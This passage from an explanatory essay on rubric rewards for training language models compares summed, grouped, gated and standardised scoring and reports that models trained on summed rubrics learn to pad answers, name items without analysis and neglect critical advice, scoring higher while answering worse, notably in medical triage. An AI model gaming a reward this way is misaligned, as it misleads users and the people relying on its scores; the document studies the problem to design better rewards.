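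The test of different weights is less conclusive. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weights of duplicate and formatting criteria to zero, and penalised needless tests. But a medical rubric has about 30 criteria, and if they start with equal weights, any three ordinary ones can still make up for a critical one. When scores are summed, the other criteria can offset a critical one unless its weight exceeds their combined weight, and the researchers didn't try weights that large.

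ProRubric has a language model sort each list into two to five groups. In medical triage, the groups cover ruling out dangerous conditions, investigating further, and deciding where the patient should go. Each group's description ends with a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that removes all credit for that group. The judge returns one verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted sum of those verdicts.

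In medicine, ProRubric did about as well as implicit aggregation, which gives the judge the whole list. With the 8-billion-parameter model, implicit aggregation scored slightly higher on appropriateness, at 47.6 compared with 45.8. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group did about as well as the all-or-nothing version. The researchers therefore don't claim that requiring every criterion in a group is the best rule. None of the better versions scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

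None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Fine-tuning on example answers from the rubric dataset, each the best of six by rubric score, did better. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric, although its scores fell more on some tests outside its training. Using a rubric to select good answers can therefore be much safer than optimising hard against its score.

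Part of the loss came from the wrong combining rule and part from a missing criterion. The researchers added a criterion for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. Under the sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. Adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1. The researchers don't count the new criterion as part of their method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria check.

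Motwani and colleagues got a different result when they trained Qwen3-4B on a fixed rubric and had the judge score the whole list at once. Performance on physician-validated criteria improved by 7.5%. But they built their rubric from HealthBench's own criteria, and they limited the model's answers to 1,024 tokens, compared with 8,192 in the clinical study, which left much less room for unnecessary advice.

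### Why easy criteria win under a sum

With fixed weights, raising the probability of meeting a criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to the criterion's weight, no matter how hard it is to meet. A correct triage decision and a reminder to drink water add the same reward if their weights are equal. The reminder is much easier to learn, so training on the weighted sum favours it.

Grouping changes this. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, and one group contains the triage decision and two easy reminders. The model gets the triage decision right 20% of the time and includes each reminder 90% of the time. If the three events are independent, the gain in expected reward per unit of added probability is:

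| Criterion | Sum | Group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Triage decision | 0.033 | 0.081 |
| Either reminder | 0.033 | 0.018 |

A reminder now helps only when the other two parts are also present, which is rare. Adding the triage decision usually means that all three parts are present, so improving it is worth more than four times as much as improving the reminder.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentives directly on 300 clinical cases before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100:

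| Edit | Sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the scores were added together, an answer could score about 6 points higher by dropping its key advice and naming one extra item. Grouping removed the reward for naming the item, and ProRubric penalised the needless test.

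However, deleting the key advice hardly changed the reward under any of the rules. The reward fell by less than a point with both the original and the grouped criteria, no more than it changed after a paraphrase. Grouping therefore seems to help more by not rewarding padding than by penalizing the loss of crucial advice.

### Domains other than medicine

The researchers also trained models on science, dialogue and writing. To compare the domains, they judged answers to 200 prompts from each by four general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids unhelpful material. The table shows how much appropriateness changed from the untrained model.

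| Domain | Sum of criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Only writing improved under the sum. In dialogue, the decline was small, and both judges without a rubric preferred the trained model. In science, one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, almost always preferred the trained model, while the other, GPT-5.6-luna, usually preferred the untrained one. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, so which model's answers are better depends on how much the reader values brevity.

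The edit test explains some of these differences. Naming an item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but not in science. Science criteria often require a derivation, so mentioning the right term doesn't satisfy them. But adding correct, unrequested material raised the reward in all four domains, including by 18.9 points in writing and 17.9 in dialogue. The incentive to pad answers was about as strong in writing as in dialogue, yet writing improved. The researchers suggest that writing models may work the added material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open.

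In science, the original wording of the criteria also limited how much a new rule for combining scores could help. Grouping the criteria, judging them as a whole and rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of a research question, the plain sum did better than ProRubric.

### Gating on essential criteria

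A more direct way to stop easy criteria from making up for a critical failure is to give the failing answer no reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion as essential or additional. An answer gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum. If urgent care is an essential criterion in the fever rubric, answer 2 gets 0, whatever the weights, instead of 0.58.

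Gating can leave the model with nothing to learn from. Suppose 10% of its answers meet the essential criterion, and training compares eight answers at a time. In 43% of groups, all eight answers fail and get the same reward, so the comparison doesn't show which are closer to being right. Adding up the scores would still distinguish between them.

A gate also reduces the benefit of averaging out the judge's errors, because one wrong verdict on an essential criterion can remove the entire reward. Yu and colleagues' judge was right about 95.0% of criteria, but with about three criteria per answer, it scored only 87.3% of answers without a mistake. To make the verdicts more reliable, they have a language model extract a value from the answer where possible, without showing it the correct value, which it might copy. A program then compares the two values. On answers designed to fool the judge,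 this reduced false passes from 21.2% to 18.0%.

Yu and colleagues tested the whole method on a model that answers questions about images. With three training datasets, the model averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 when training checked only the final answer. The method also adds criteria for intermediate steps and rescales the scores, so the gate may account for only part of the improvement.

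### Rebalancing neglected dimensions

Even when no single criterion is critical, summing the scores can lead a model to neglect a whole aspect of quality. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. As training raised the total score, the communication style score stagnated. Scores on criteria about conciseness, which belong mostly to that dimension or overlap with it, fell steadily.

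The weights partly explain the decline. Dimensions with many criteria have a large combined weight, and the dimensions that declined had less. If all criteria count equally, describing accuracy with ten criteria and style with one gives accuracy ten times the weight. The splitting bias has a similar effect when people assign weights, but here the effect comes from adding up the criteria.

The obvious remedy, scoring each dimension and taking a plain average, did worse than the original sum in Xia and colleagues' test. Dimensions with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because influence also depends on how much the scores vary. If the style scores of eight answers range from 0 to 1 and their accuracy scores range only from 0.7 to 0.8, style determines most of the comparisons. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) similarly treats the weight of a criterion and the scaling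 of its score as separate choices.

Xia and colleagues instead standardise the scores on each dimension within the group of answers to a prompt. They subtract the group's average score, divide by its standard deviation, and then average the dimensions with equal weight. The table shows average performance late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

| Benchmark | Sum of criteria | Standardised dimensions |
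|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.7 |

The gain was smallest in medicine, where the original weights were most balanced. A simpler method that drops 30% or 50% of the criteria at random did about as well in medicine but worse on the other three benchmarks. Averaging unstandardised dimensions scored 64.8 on Arena-Hard.

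Standardising makes the exchange rates between dimensions depend on the other answers in the group. If seven of eight answers meet the only style criterion, the one that fails gets −2.6 for style. If only half meet it, an answer that fails gets −1. How much people care about style presumably doesn't depend on how many other answers got it right. The designers also chose equal weights for all dimensions rather than estimating what people value.

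Xia and colleagues also compared rubrics with a scalar reward model trained on human preferences, Skywork-Reward-V2. Training on that model alone gave 77.1 on Arena-Hard, well above either rubric method. Adding the summed rubric raised this to 78.1. The best result, 79.6, came from removing the part of the preference score that the rubric dimensions could predict and adding the rest as another dimension. The added dimension can capture qualities that the rubric leaves out, but it also brings in the preference model's errors. The researchers tested this method only on chat.

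Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, keep the sum but change how training uses it. Two answers can have the same total while meeting different criteria, and standard training treats every word of an answer as equally responsible for it. Their method estimates which words are relevant to each criterion and gives those words more of the credit or blame. This improved performance on medical and science benchmarks by 4.2% on average over standard rubric training. The method can help a model learn faster from a good reward, but it can't correct a sum that ranks answers wrongly, because it leaves their total rewards unchanged.

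### A wrong rule is a misspecified reward

A model of someone's reward includes features and a rule for combining them. If the rule is wrong, the model can be misspecified even when it has every relevant feature and the judge measures each one perfectly. Fitting weights to people's choices then goes wrong in the same way it does when a feature is missing.

In the medical example, suppose a persuasive argument adds 1 to the reward when the diagnosis is right and subtracts 1 when it is wrong. In the training data, 90% of the pairs that differ only in persuasiveness have the right diagnosis. People choose the more persuasive answer in 73% of pairs when the diagnosis is right and 27% when it is wrong, or 68% overall. A weighted sum fitted to these pairs gives persuasiveness a weight of +0.78, so it rewards persuasive arguments even for wrong diagnoses. This error matters little while most diagnoses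 are right. But a program that searches for high-scoring answers could make it much worse, since persuasive writing is often easier to produce than a correct diagnosis.

Adding the product of the two features, "correct and persuasive", would fix this example. But a rubric with 30 criteria has 435 possible pairs. Adding a product for each would raise the number of weights from 30 to 465, so by the d/n rate, a learner would need about 15 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Groups and gates avoid most of these extra comparisons because a designer decides in advance which criteria interact. Like a short list of features, they save comparisons only if the designer is right.

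A developer can test a rule with a few questions before fitting the weights. The developer shows people two answers that both give the right diagnosis and differ only in persuasiveness, then repeats the comparison with the wrong diagnosis in both. If people consistently reverse their preference, no fixed weights on the two criteria can represent their choices.
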